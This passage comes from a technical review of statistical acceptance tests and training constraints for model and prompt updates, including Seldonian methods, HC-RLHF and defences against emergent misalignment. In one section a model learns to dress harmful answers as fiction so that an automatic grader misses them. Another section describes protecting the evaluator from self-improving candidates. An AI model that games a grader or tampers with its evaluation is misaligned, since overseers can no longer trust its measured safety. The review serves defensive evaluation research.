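With a 5% error level and 80% power, about 7,200 paired items are enough to detect a gain of five points, and about 180,000 are enough to detect a gain of one point. The same numbers apply to non-inferiority tests, so if an update leaves refusals exactly as they were, about 7,200 paired requests are enough to show that refusals have not fallen by five points.

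The bound is conservative because it allows for the worst case, in which the two models disagree on every item. Models before and after a small update usually agree on most items. If they disagree on 10%, a standard approximation shows that the test needs about 240 items to detect a five-point gain and 6,200 to detect a one-point gain. In either calculation, halving the gain the test must detect roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

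*The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) recommends testing updates to language models with seven billion weights on at least 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which takes about three minutes on a small graphics processor. If the original and updated models disagree on 10% of the questions, this test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.5 points. The paper's protocol also calculates the smallest difference an AI judge's comparison could have detected, so that developers don't mistake an uninformative result for evidence that nothing changed.

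### Why many tests need a shared error budget

A developer who tests 20 useless candidates at a 5% error level has a 64% chance of accepting at least one, if the errors are independent. With 100 candidates the chance is over 99%. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues divide a single error budget $\delta$ among all the tests. They prove that if test $k$ accepts a candidate with no real gain with probability at most $\alpha_k$, given everything that happened before it, and the $\alpha_k$ add up to no more than $\delta$, then

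$$P(\text{the developer ever accepts an update that is no improvement}) \le \delta.$$

The proof adds up the error probabilities of the individual tests, which doesn't require the tests to be independent. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's true score on the tested measure never falls from one accepted update to the next.

One suitable division is $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$, because the shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however many tests there are. The table shows how this raises the standard of evidence when $\delta$ is 5%. The last column uses the conservative bound with 80% power.

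| Test | Error level | Wins needed in 30 disagreements | Items sufficient for a five-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test with no shared budget | 5% | 20 | 7,200 |
| 1st | 2.5% | 21 | 8,100 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 22 | 9,600 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 25 | 13,100 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 27 | 18,200 |

A failed test uses up its share of the budget too. Otherwise a developer could keep testing until something passed by luck.

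Wu and colleagues measured false acceptances in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 proposals each, in which a program adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method. When the program adopted every change that did better on eight sampled problems, 76.5% of runs included at least one false acceptance. With a further test under a shared budget, no run did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but this took about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A further test at a constant 5% level also produced no false acceptances, and it took slightly fewer evaluations than the shared-budget test. The results therefore support testing on more data, but not the shared budget in particular.

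In the simulations with noisier results, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3.4% and 4.0% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved updates that had no effect, not harmful updates. When the available gains were small, the budget also cut the number of good updates accepted per run from 1.3 to 0.3.

### Looking at the results early

The $p$-value test is valid only if the developer fixes the number of items in advance. A developer who checks $p$ after every item and stops as soon as it falls below 5% gives a useless candidate many chances to pass. An e-value avoids this problem. It measures evidence as the winnings from a series of bets that the candidate is better.

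The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of it on each disagreement. A win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the average wealth never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ to $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 5\%$, the developer can check after every item and accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses.

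This flexibility reduces power somewhat. A candidate with 20 wins and 10 losses passes the fixed test, but the bettor would finish with a wealth of only 3.2. E-values also work with a shared budget, and the threshold for the tenth test in the table would be 2,200.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses this method to decide which changes to keep when a language model's prompt (its written instructions) is repeatedly revised while the weights stay fixed. The usual rule, greedy acceptance, keeps any change that raises the score on a small test set. If a revised prompt is only as good as the old one, and their results differ on eight of 40 questions, the revised prompt will still score higher 36% of the time by chance.

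The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models and 40 test questions. When no large gain was available and the models' answers varied randomly, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run on maths problems. On 120 separate questions, 72% to 100% of these changes showed no benefit. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest had no net loss even though none of its changes helped. PACE made fewer than one change per run on average, and accuracy stayed near its starting level.

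ZayxShawn also planted a harmful instruction that a revision could remove. PACE removed it and made no other changes. Greedy acceptance usually found the same improvement, but 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted were useless or harmful. With a less harmful instruction, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18, so PACE's stricter rule missed part of a real improvement.

PACE limits the error for each candidate but not for the whole run, so false acceptances can accumulate over many changes. Its proof also requires candidates to be independent of the test data, but PACE reuses the same 40 questions while revising the prompt, so later candidates are not independent. The proof therefore only partly explains the low error rates found in experiments.

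### When each update is only a little worse

A non-inferiority test has another weakness, even when every measurement is exact. An update that passes may be slightly worse than the incumbent, and it then becomes the incumbent for the next test, so small losses can add up. Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep. If each new drug may be slightly worse than the last, a series of successful trials can end with a poor drug.

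Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this risk for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time. Feng and colleagues simulated models scored on sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update could pass if neither score fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

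In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that got worse alternated with each proposal. When the test compared each proposal with the last approved model, nearly nine updates passed on average, and both scores fell from about 79% to 72%. When a proposal had to be acceptable against every model approved so far, both scores stayed at about 78%.

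Comparing only with the first model also worked in that simulation, but it failed in another, where the proposals first improved and then alternately got worse and better. Scores fell back to 75% because even the weaker proposals were better than the original model and were accepted. With the other two comparisons, scores ended at about 80%. Comparing only with the first model therefore protects the original quality but not later gains.

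These simulations assume that the patient population does not change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) drops that assumption.

### Margin, tolerance and anchor

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, extend this analysis to models with many abilities. They divide the test into categories, such as maths and refusals, and accept a candidate only if

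$$\bar s(\text{candidate}) - \bar s(\text{incumbent}) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad s_c(\text{candidate}) \ge a_c - \eta \ \text{ for every category } c.$$

Here $s_c$ is the measured score in category $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average over all categories. The margin $\tau$ is the smallest average gain that counts as an improvement. The tolerance $\eta$ is the largest drop below the anchor $a_c$ that the test allows in any category. The anchor can be the incumbent's score, the first model's score or the best score so far.

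Suppose the tolerance is two points, the margin is half a point, and each update raises maths by three points and lowers refusals by two.

| Accepted updates | Maths | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 93% | 63.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |
| 20 | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |

If the incumbent is the anchor, all twenty updates pass, and refusals lose 40 points while the average rises. If the first model is the anchor, the second update fails, because it would put refusals four points below their starting level. Hamm and Zhang prove that such chains can occur whenever the incumbent is the anchor and there is room for the other category to rise. With the first model as the anchor, they prove that no category ever falls more than

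$$\eta + 2\bar\varepsilon$$

below its start, however many updates pass, as long as no measured score is off by more than $\bar\varepsilon$. Here that means two points plus estimation error. Using the best score so far as the anchor gives the same protection relative to each category's best earlier level.

The estimation error, $2\bar\varepsilon$, can be much larger than the tolerance. With six categories, 20 decisions and a total risk of error of 5%, it is more than 40 points if each category has 100 items, and a little over four points if each has 10,000. These are worst-case figures, but a developer who sets a two-point tolerance on a small test has a far weaker guarantee than the tolerance suggests.

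Hamm and Zhang tested the rules with Qwen3-4B, a small language model that repeatedly revised its own prompt for six kinds of maths problem. In 13 of 30 runs with no anchor, the rule accepted a prompt that left at least one category more than 20 points below its starting score. In one run, a single change raised the average score from 39% to 61% but lowered the geometry score from 29% to 8%. Later changes had reversed all these losses by the end of the runs, so testing only the final prompts would have missed them.

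No category was lost in this way in the 30 runs with the first or best score as the anchor, or in the 15 runs with the incumbent as the anchor. But the incumbent runs accepted only about four changes each, too few for small losses to add up, so the evidence for accumulation comes from the proof and from simulations. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations of 300 decisions, when gains in one category strongly tended to harm others, a category was lost in 20% to 58% of runs with the incumbent as the anchor and in less than 1% with either of the fixed-level anchors.

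*SAGE* (2026) also found that averages can hide losses when a language model revises the written skills it works from. It measured how often accepted revisions broke tasks that the model had already solved. On two benchmarks, a statistical test with a check for such losses reduced this rate from 36.5% and 42.8% to zero. But SAGE compares each revision with the version it would replace, so its check does not limit the total loss over many revisions.

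### Using the same test items again

Using fresh items for every test is expensive, especially in medicine, where experts may have to label them, but reusing a test set lets later candidates adapt to it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this adaptation from two other sources of false acceptances: picking the luckiest of several candidates and running many tests. A shared error budget accounts for the number of candidates and tests, but the usual calculation assumes that the test items did not influence the candidates.

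Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, returns only the decision to whoever produces the next candidate, and keeps all scores secret. The test set can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of decisions. If there are $K$ candidates per round and $p$ of them have passed before round $t$, the number of possible sequences is

$$\binom{t-1}{p}K^p.$$

For each sequence of decisions, the next candidates don't depend on the test items, so an ordinary test is valid. REUSE divides the error budget among all the sequences that could have occurred. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), aimed at medical software, had already treated the possible decisions as a tree of tests that share one error budget.

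In Hamm and Zhang's version of the calculation, a test set about three times as large as one fresh set can serve 50 decisions with six categories, if no more than five candidates pass. Using fresh items for every decision would require 50 sets.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on small classifiers that predict forest type from map data. A language model proposed changes to the classifiers' design over 200 rounds, and the researchers retrained a classifier for each proposal. With 2,000 test items, choosing the top scorer in each round produced 75 false acceptances in 30 runs, about a fifth of all acceptances, while REUSE produced none. Accuracy rose by about seven points with both methods, so the false acceptances did little harm to the final average. Dividing the error budget equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also prevented false acceptances, but accuracy rose by only 2.35 points.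 REUSE allows much more error in the first rounds, which probably explains why it detected gains that the equal division missed.

Another way to reuse data is to draw a new random sample from a fixed pool for each test, as Wu and colleagues did with images in their two tests. The guarantee then holds even if the developer has seen the earlier results, but it covers accuracy only on that pool. A model could learn the pool's peculiarities and still do no better on images outside it.

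Reusing a test set makes an acceptance test stricter in one common case, when developers chose the current model because it scored highest on that set. The winner's curse has probably inflated that score, and an update has to beat it on the same items. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use this effect by combining the stored scores with an exact paired test. In 224 sets of experiments with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, their method reliably blocked updates that caused forgetting or overfitting and still accepted beneficial ones.

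### Which results concern weights

Evidence about updates to trained models comes from Wu and colleagues' image classifier, Sun and colleagues' retrained classifiers, and Chen and Li's language models. Feng and colleagues simulated prediction models. The experiments in PACE, TAME and SAGE changed only prompts or other written instructions, leaving the language models' weights fixed.

The proofs behind these tests hold whether the candidate differs from the incumbent by a sentence in its prompt or by a billion weights, because the tests use only the two systems' results on the same items. The proofs do require the developer to freeze both systems before the test and draw the items properly.

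The error rates measured with prompts may not carry over to fine-tuning, because they depend on how many candidates a developer tries and how many of those are good. Rewriting a prompt takes seconds and fine-tuning can take hours, so developers usually test fewer sets of weights. Fine-tuning can also affect behaviour that nobody thought to include in a category, and an update that removes one of two redundant safeguards may not change any score.

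When changing a model's weights, developers also have to distinguish between the model and its training method. Wu and colleagues point out that accepting one trained model guarantees nothing about the next model trained in the same way. For example, the maths-trained versions of OLMo complied with harmful requests at different rates depending on the random seed, so a developer who tested one version and deployed another would be deploying an untested model.

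Two protocols for fine-tuned language models already include several of these checks. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a release test for updates to a model with four billion weights. A candidate must show a significant improvement, lose no more than five points on the test set of any earlier release, and lose no more than two points on a fixed set of general tasks. A check that nobody has run counts as a failure. These limits prevent gradual decline only if the reference scores stay fixed. If each release sets a new reference score, losses of two points per release can add up.

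*The Resolution Blind Spot* compares each candidate with both the original model and the incumbent. It also advises that when developers collect new data, they retrain from the original model instead of stacking small updates.

### What strictness costs

A test that rejects every update makes no false acceptances, so a low error rate is of little use without a record of the good updates the test accepts. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations with 100 items per category, their full guarantee required a margin of 19 points, and the test accepted one update in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 items per category and moderate conflict between categories, using the first model as the anchor achieved 86% of the gain possible with exact scores.

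Smaller margins don't provide the guarantee but can still help. When Qwen3-4B revised a prompt that was already good without a margin, the average score fell by more than two points at some stage in 7 of 10 runs. A margin of one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, prevented all such falls and reduced the final gain only from 3.7 to 3.4 points. Anchors reduced the gain more. When the starting prompt was weak, greedy acceptance gained 44 points, compared with 37 when the anchor was the first model and 34 when it was the best earlier scores.

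Shared error budgets become more restrictive as the series goes on. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulated settings, a test with at most 512 items had a 29% chance of detecting a small gain at a 5% error level. Under a shared budget, that chance fell below 5% by the tenth test, and even the best possible test would have had only a 15% chance. Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 rounds, so the budget becomes available again later. The guarantee then covers each window but not the whole series.

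A developer can also accept a few mistakes and limit their share. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that controls the expected proportion of accepted updates that are worse than the incumbent by at least a set tolerance. The paper reports tests on the prompts, memory and other software around two language models, again with fixed weights. On average, 46% of the updates accepted by greedy acceptance were not improvements, compared with 3% for TRUST. Two tests with a shared budget, in the style of Wu and colleagues, accepted only three updates in all their runs, so they usually produced no gain, while TRUST gained about 25 points.

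TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Its settings allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to be at least ten points worse, and smaller losses did not count as errors. Because TRUST compares each update only with the version it would replace, these losses could add up.

For updates to weights, running the test may take little time compared with training. Wu and colleagues spent about four hours training and 32 seconds running each test's images through the two models. Collecting and labelling good test items can take much longer than running the test. Chen and Li's method shortens evaluation by ending a test once the remaining items can no longer change the decision, which saved over 70% of the evaluation budget on harmful updates.

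## Using both, with separate data for the constraint and the test

An acceptance test alone may require many training runs before a candidate passes, and a constraint alone leaves the finished model unmeasured. Supporters of using both apply the constraint to steer the search towards good candidates, so that more of them can pass. They then test the chosen candidate on data that the search never used, and it goes into use only if it passes. If the constraint works badly, the developer loses a training run, but a damaged model is unlikely to reach users.

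Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues turned this idea into a general recipe in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call algorithms that follow it Seldonian, after the character Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

### How a Seldonian algorithm works

The user chooses a measure $g$ of unwanted behaviour, which is above zero when a model is unacceptable, and an error level $\delta$. If the algorithm $a$ turns a dataset $D$ into a model $a(D)$, it must satisfy

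$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability refers to the data. If many developers each collected their own dataset and ran the algorithm with $\delta$ at 5%, at most about 5% of them would end up with an unacceptable model. Thomas and colleagues' algorithms have four steps:

1. Split the data into a small part for the search and a large part for the test. In their main examples, the search gets 20%.
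2. Using only the search data, find the model that does best on the main task among those likely to pass the test.
3. Run that one candidate on the test data and calculate an upper bound on $g$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "no solution found".

One way to calculate the bound is Student's t-test. If the $m$ test items give measurements with average $\bar z$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound is

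$$U=\bar z+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from a standard table and is about 1.65 for large samples and $\delta=5\%$. During the search, the algorithm predicts this bound from the search data and doubles the margin added to the average.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful requests and wants a model that complies with at most 5% of them. The search uses 200 requests and the test uses the other 800. A candidate that complies with 3% of the test requests has an upper bound of 4.0%, so it passes. During the search, the doubled margin puts the predicted upper bound for a 3% rate just under 5%, so the search rejects candidates with rates much above 3%. This caution is useful because a model with a true rate of 4% is acceptable but would pass the test slightly less than half the time, while one with a true rate of 3% would pass about 93% of the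 time.

The guarantee comes entirely from the test. An unacceptable model can pass only if the upper bound falls below the true value of $g$, and a valid bound does so with probability at most $\delta$. This is true however the algorithm chose the candidate, as long as the test data did not influence the choice. The constraint in the search affects only how often the algorithm finds a solution and how good that solution is.

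The t-test is approximate, and Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on it quasi-Seldonian. In the example, a model with a true rate just above 5% would pass about 8% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for any measurement with a limited range, but its margin here would be 4.3 points, so the candidate with a 3% rate would fail.

An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. When an update ends this way, the developer keeps the current model, which can be harmful if the update was meant to remove a dangerous behavior.

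### Adding a test to a penalty

Thomas and colleagues compared their Seldonian algorithm with a standard algorithm whose objective penalised low blood sugar. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, both algorithms adjusted a rule for how much insulin a patient should inject before a meal. The standard algorithm often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The comparison favours combining a constrained search with a test over using a penalty alone, but it doesn't separate the effect of the search from that of the test.

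A second experiment used entrance exams to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Three standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The quasi-Seldonian methods kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

One of these methods also included a soft penalty on the difference between the groups. With a penalty alone, the model can still discriminate if the penalty strength $\lambda$ is too low. Here the search and the test both apply the same limit regardless of $\lambda$, so the algorithm is unlikely to return a model that exceeds it, even if $\lambda$ is poorly chosen.

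### Where the method came from

The approach grew out of work on programs that choose advertisements. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) wanted to replace a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with little risk that the new one would perform worse. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the Seldonian framework, treats this as a special case where the only constraint is that performance should improve.

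The 2015 method uses a fifth of the data for the search and tests only one policy on the rest, because testing several on the same data would raise the risk of wrongly accepting one.

When data were scarce, the search often chose a policy that seemed sure to pass and then failed. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh dealt with this by adding a built-in constraint. The algorithm had to mix any new policy $\pi$ with the old one, $\pi_0$:

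$$\pi_{\text{mixed}}=\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_0$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, an action that the old policy chose 40% of the time could end up with a probability between 20% and 70%. The algorithm selected $\alpha$ by repeatedly training on some of the search data and checking the result on the rest. On Mountain Car, a standard control problem, the constraint reduced the data needed for a certified improvement from 900 recorded attempts to 400. This supports the main claim for combining the safeguards, because the constraint helped candidates pass without using the test data. However, Mountain Car is a tiny problem compared with fine-tuning a language model.

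They also ran the method repeatedly, starting each round from the policies it had already accepted. Bad policies passed less than 0.6% of the time, well below the permitted 5%. These runs reused test data from earlier rounds, which could bias later tests, though the researchers expected the effect to be small. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects an error in the original paper, changing the upper bound on the chance of at least one bad acceptance in $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$. Ten rounds at 5% each could therefore carry a risk of up to 50%, unless the developer divides a fixed total allowed error probability among them.

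### High-confidence constraints for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian recipe to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Their version, HC-RLHF, uses two scoring models trained on human comparisons: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Fine-tuning maximises the reward while keeping

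$$\hat{\mathbb E}[C]+K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb S}[C]\le\tau .$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb E}[C]$ and $\hat{\mathbb S}[C]$ are the average and standard deviation of the cost over sampled answers, and $\tau$ is the limit. The factor $K(\delta)$ adds twice the margin of the later test and an allowance for the small batch of answers at each training step. The algorithm enforces the limit with a penalty whose strength it adjusts during training, so the developer doesn't have to guess a fixed $\lambda$. The finished model then answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test on the scores determines whether the model is released.

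In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B, using resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts and an error level of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that was unsafe by the method's own measure. This is only weak evidence for the guarantee, because a method with a true failure rate of 9.5% would have about a 5% chance of producing no unsafe models in 30 runs. Every candidate also passed the test, so the experiment can't show what the test adds to the constraint.

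Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost but has no extra margin and no final test. They trained Llama3.2-3B with 72,000 prompts, reserved 4,000 for the test, and ran each method once at each of five cost limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but exceeded the stricter ones of −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. The extra margin during training probably explains the difference, since the final test can only accept or reject a model.

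The method requires control over training. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else's algorithm has already trained. A developer who obtains a finished model can still run the acceptance test but cannot constrain the search that produced the model.

### Change control plans for medical devices

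The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar combination to medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers generally need a new review before they make changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. They can instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews together with the device.

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. Changes that follow an authorised plan need no further application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers when a change still requires an application.

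The edition it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data of the same kind, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for automatic updates. They should fix the acceptance criteria in advance and keep the test data separate from the data used to train the model or choose between versions. The test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. This makes the test harder than a Seldonian one, in which the search and test data come from the same dataset and share its peculiarities.

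If a manufacturer releases an update that failed the criteria, it has departed from its plan, and FDA may respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

These plans restrict how manufacturers may retrain a model, but they don't necessarily limit how far its weights or outputs can move. They are therefore looser than a projector or a penalty, and more depends on the test. Feng and colleagues observed that the FDA's original 2019 proposal contained no specific rule for accepting changes. Under the 2024 edition, manufacturers propose the criteria and the agency reviews them, so protection against bio-creep depends on what each plan compares an update with.

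Under that edition, however, a manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one must use the version of the existing device from before any changes under the plan. The changed version can serve as a comparison only after it has been through its own later review.

### When the constraint and the test share a measure

The main objection to combining the safeguards is that they may not be independent. A Seldonian search uses the form of the test to look for a model that will pass it. If the search and the test use the same measure, a successful search leaves little for the test to reject, as in Chittepu and colleagues' 30 runs.

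Using separate data partly answers this objection. A search might find a model that complies with only 1% of the 200 harmful requests used for the constraint, because it has learned to recognise their wording, but with 15% of other harmful requests. The 800 test requests would almost certainly reveal the higher rate. Even a test that rarely rejects a model is informative, because without it the developer can only predict how the model will behave on new requests.

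Separate data can't correct a flawed measure, however. Suppose an automatic grader detects 90% of harmful answers written plainly but only 10% of those presented as fiction. A model that gives plain harmful answers to 20% of requests has a measured rate of 18%. If training teaches it to present the same answers as fiction, the measured rate falls to 2%, although the model still gives harmful answers to 20% of requests. Testing on more new requests would only make the estimate of the measured rate more precise, with an upper bound of about 2.4% for 4,000 requests and 2.02% for a million.

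This problem is more serious for language models than for the diabetes simulation, where the algorithm could measure blood sugar directly. Chittepu and colleagues' cost model learned from labels that mark the more harmful of two answers, and its training formula uses only the difference between the two answers' costs. The costs would fit the labels equally well if five were added to each, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning, even though the 30 runs used zero as the safety limit. The limit also applies to the average cost, so many very harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

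A test can catch more of these errors if it uses a different measure from the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two Llama3.2-3B models' answers to 100 new prompts, though this comparison was not part of the acceptance decision. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. If the two models were equally harmless, a result this favourable to HC-RLHF would occur about 3% of the time. The improvement therefore probably extends beyond the cost model's scores, unless GPT-4 makes the same errors as the cost model.

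If the test uses a different measure from the constraint, the search predicts the test result less well and more candidates will fail. A developer can also keep the original test and add a second one with human graders or another model.

The developer also has to protect the measure from the model under test, particularly when an AI system proposes its own updates. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no candidate can alter. They also require a separate argument that the new test is valid if the developer changes the measure, because a certificate issued under the old rule doesn't cover the change.

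## Which approach limits side effects better, and at what cost

A fair comparison has to measure both how much damage from each update reaches the deployed model and how much of the wanted change survives. Damage alone is easy to minimize, because a developer can avoid it entirely by not updating the model.

A built-in constraint can reduce the damage from a modification while keeping much of the gain. An acceptance test can only pass or reject a candidate as it is, so users get both its gain and its damage, or neither.

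### What a test achieves without a constraint

*Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) compares testing each update before deciding whether to accept it with accepting every update. Robot-control models went through six rounds of self-training under a training program that worked badly, with three random seeds and equal computing resources for both methods. On one set of tasks, success fell by an average of 13.8 points when the researchers accepted every update and by 2.2 points when they tested each one on fresh trials first. Testing prevented most of the decline but did not make the training program work.

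Accepting every update is a weak baseline, though, because never updating is also an option. *Third Eye* (2026) compares one acceptance rule with never updating. The rule accepted about 22% of candidates, and the resulting models scored 0.27 points below those that kept the old weights (95% interval from 0.80 below to 0.21 above). This result gives no evidence that the rule helped, though it may have done no harm.

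A test also makes no difference when every candidate passes. In the main experiment of *The Frontier Must Grow*, a small language model trained on its own programming problems, and the test accepted all 12 candidates. In the last round, the new models failed 14% to 30% of the exam questions that their predecessors had answered correctly, although they gained more correct answers than they lost. Some of this turnover is due to chance, since retraining on the same data with a different seed also changes which questions a model gets right.

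A stricter test that required statistically significant gains would probably have rejected a real improvement. Three of the 12 candidates had gains that were not significant on the test's own questions. One of them won 25 comparisons with its predecessor and lost 19 on those questions, but won 99 and lost 55 on the separate exam.

### Five defences against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues measured both damage and learning for five training-time defences. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each training set had 5,400 examples. They then asked the models general questions unrelated to the training, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

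The evaluation also included new questions from each dataset's field. Few developers want a model that gives bad medical advice, but the medical data train the model to give it, so the rate of bad medical answers shows how much a defence still allows the model to learn. A perfect defence would leave this rate unchanged and prevent misalignment in all other areas.

Four of the defences are the KL penalty, the feature penalty LDIFS, preventive steering and inoculation prompting. The fifth mixes harmless instruction data into the training set, either at random or by a selection method that Kaczér and colleagues devised. To select examples, they first train three misaligned models on datasets other than the one they want to defend against. Each harmless example then gets the score

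$$s=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon},$$

where $L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's loss on the example's answer, $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of the misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that stops answers with very low loss from dominating. A high score means that the aligned model finds the answer much more likely than the misaligned models do, so training on it works against the shift towards misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues drop refusals from the selection because they made the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent.

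The table gives the results in per cent, with harmless data making up 5% of the training set. The first four columns of figures show misaligned answers to general questions after training on each dataset. The last two columns are averages over the four datasets.

| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent general answers | Bad answers in the trained field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
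| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random harmless data | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Selected harmless data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| Preventive steering | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |

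LDIFS did almost nothing to reduce misalignment here, although it had protected image models well. Preventive steering removed an average of 97% of the misalignment, but the models also learned much less from the training data. Adding selected harmless data removed 94% without reducing what the models learned. The KL penalty produced the most coherent answers but reduced the trained behaviour by almost half.

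A weaker KL penalty does not always solve this problem. On the medical data, ordinary fine-tuning produced 19.8% misaligned general answers and 51.7% bad medical answers. The next table shows what happened as Kaczér and colleagues raised the penalty strength $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Misaligned general answers | Bad medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
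| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |

Except on the code data, no setting removed most of the misalignment without also blocking a good part of the learning. There, with a penalty strength of 0.03, 0.5% of general answers were misaligned, and the model still learned to write insecure code, doing so 50.2% of the time compared with 51.6% without a penalty. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a stronger safety penalty raises the upper limit on how much task performance fine-tuning can lose. A higher limit doesn't mean that performance will actually fall, which is consistent with the loss varying so much between datasets.

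The KL penalty's protection also depends on keeping it in place. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues explain that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one field, and is more stable. The penalty keeps the model away from general misalignment, but further training can lead there once the penalty is removed.

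### Harmless tasks and reinforcement learning

A defence that a company applies to every fine-tuning job also affects customers whose data are harmless. Kaczér and colleagues measured this effect on arithmetic tasks in which the symbols had new meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of the task. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 1% or lower, no better than before training. The other defences matched ordinary fine-tuning or came close.

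The KL penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty, 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 48.8% with preventive steering. The penalty may therefore seriously hinder learning mainly when a task contradicts something the model has already learned, as the swapped symbols do. A company could not easily know in advance which customers have such tasks.

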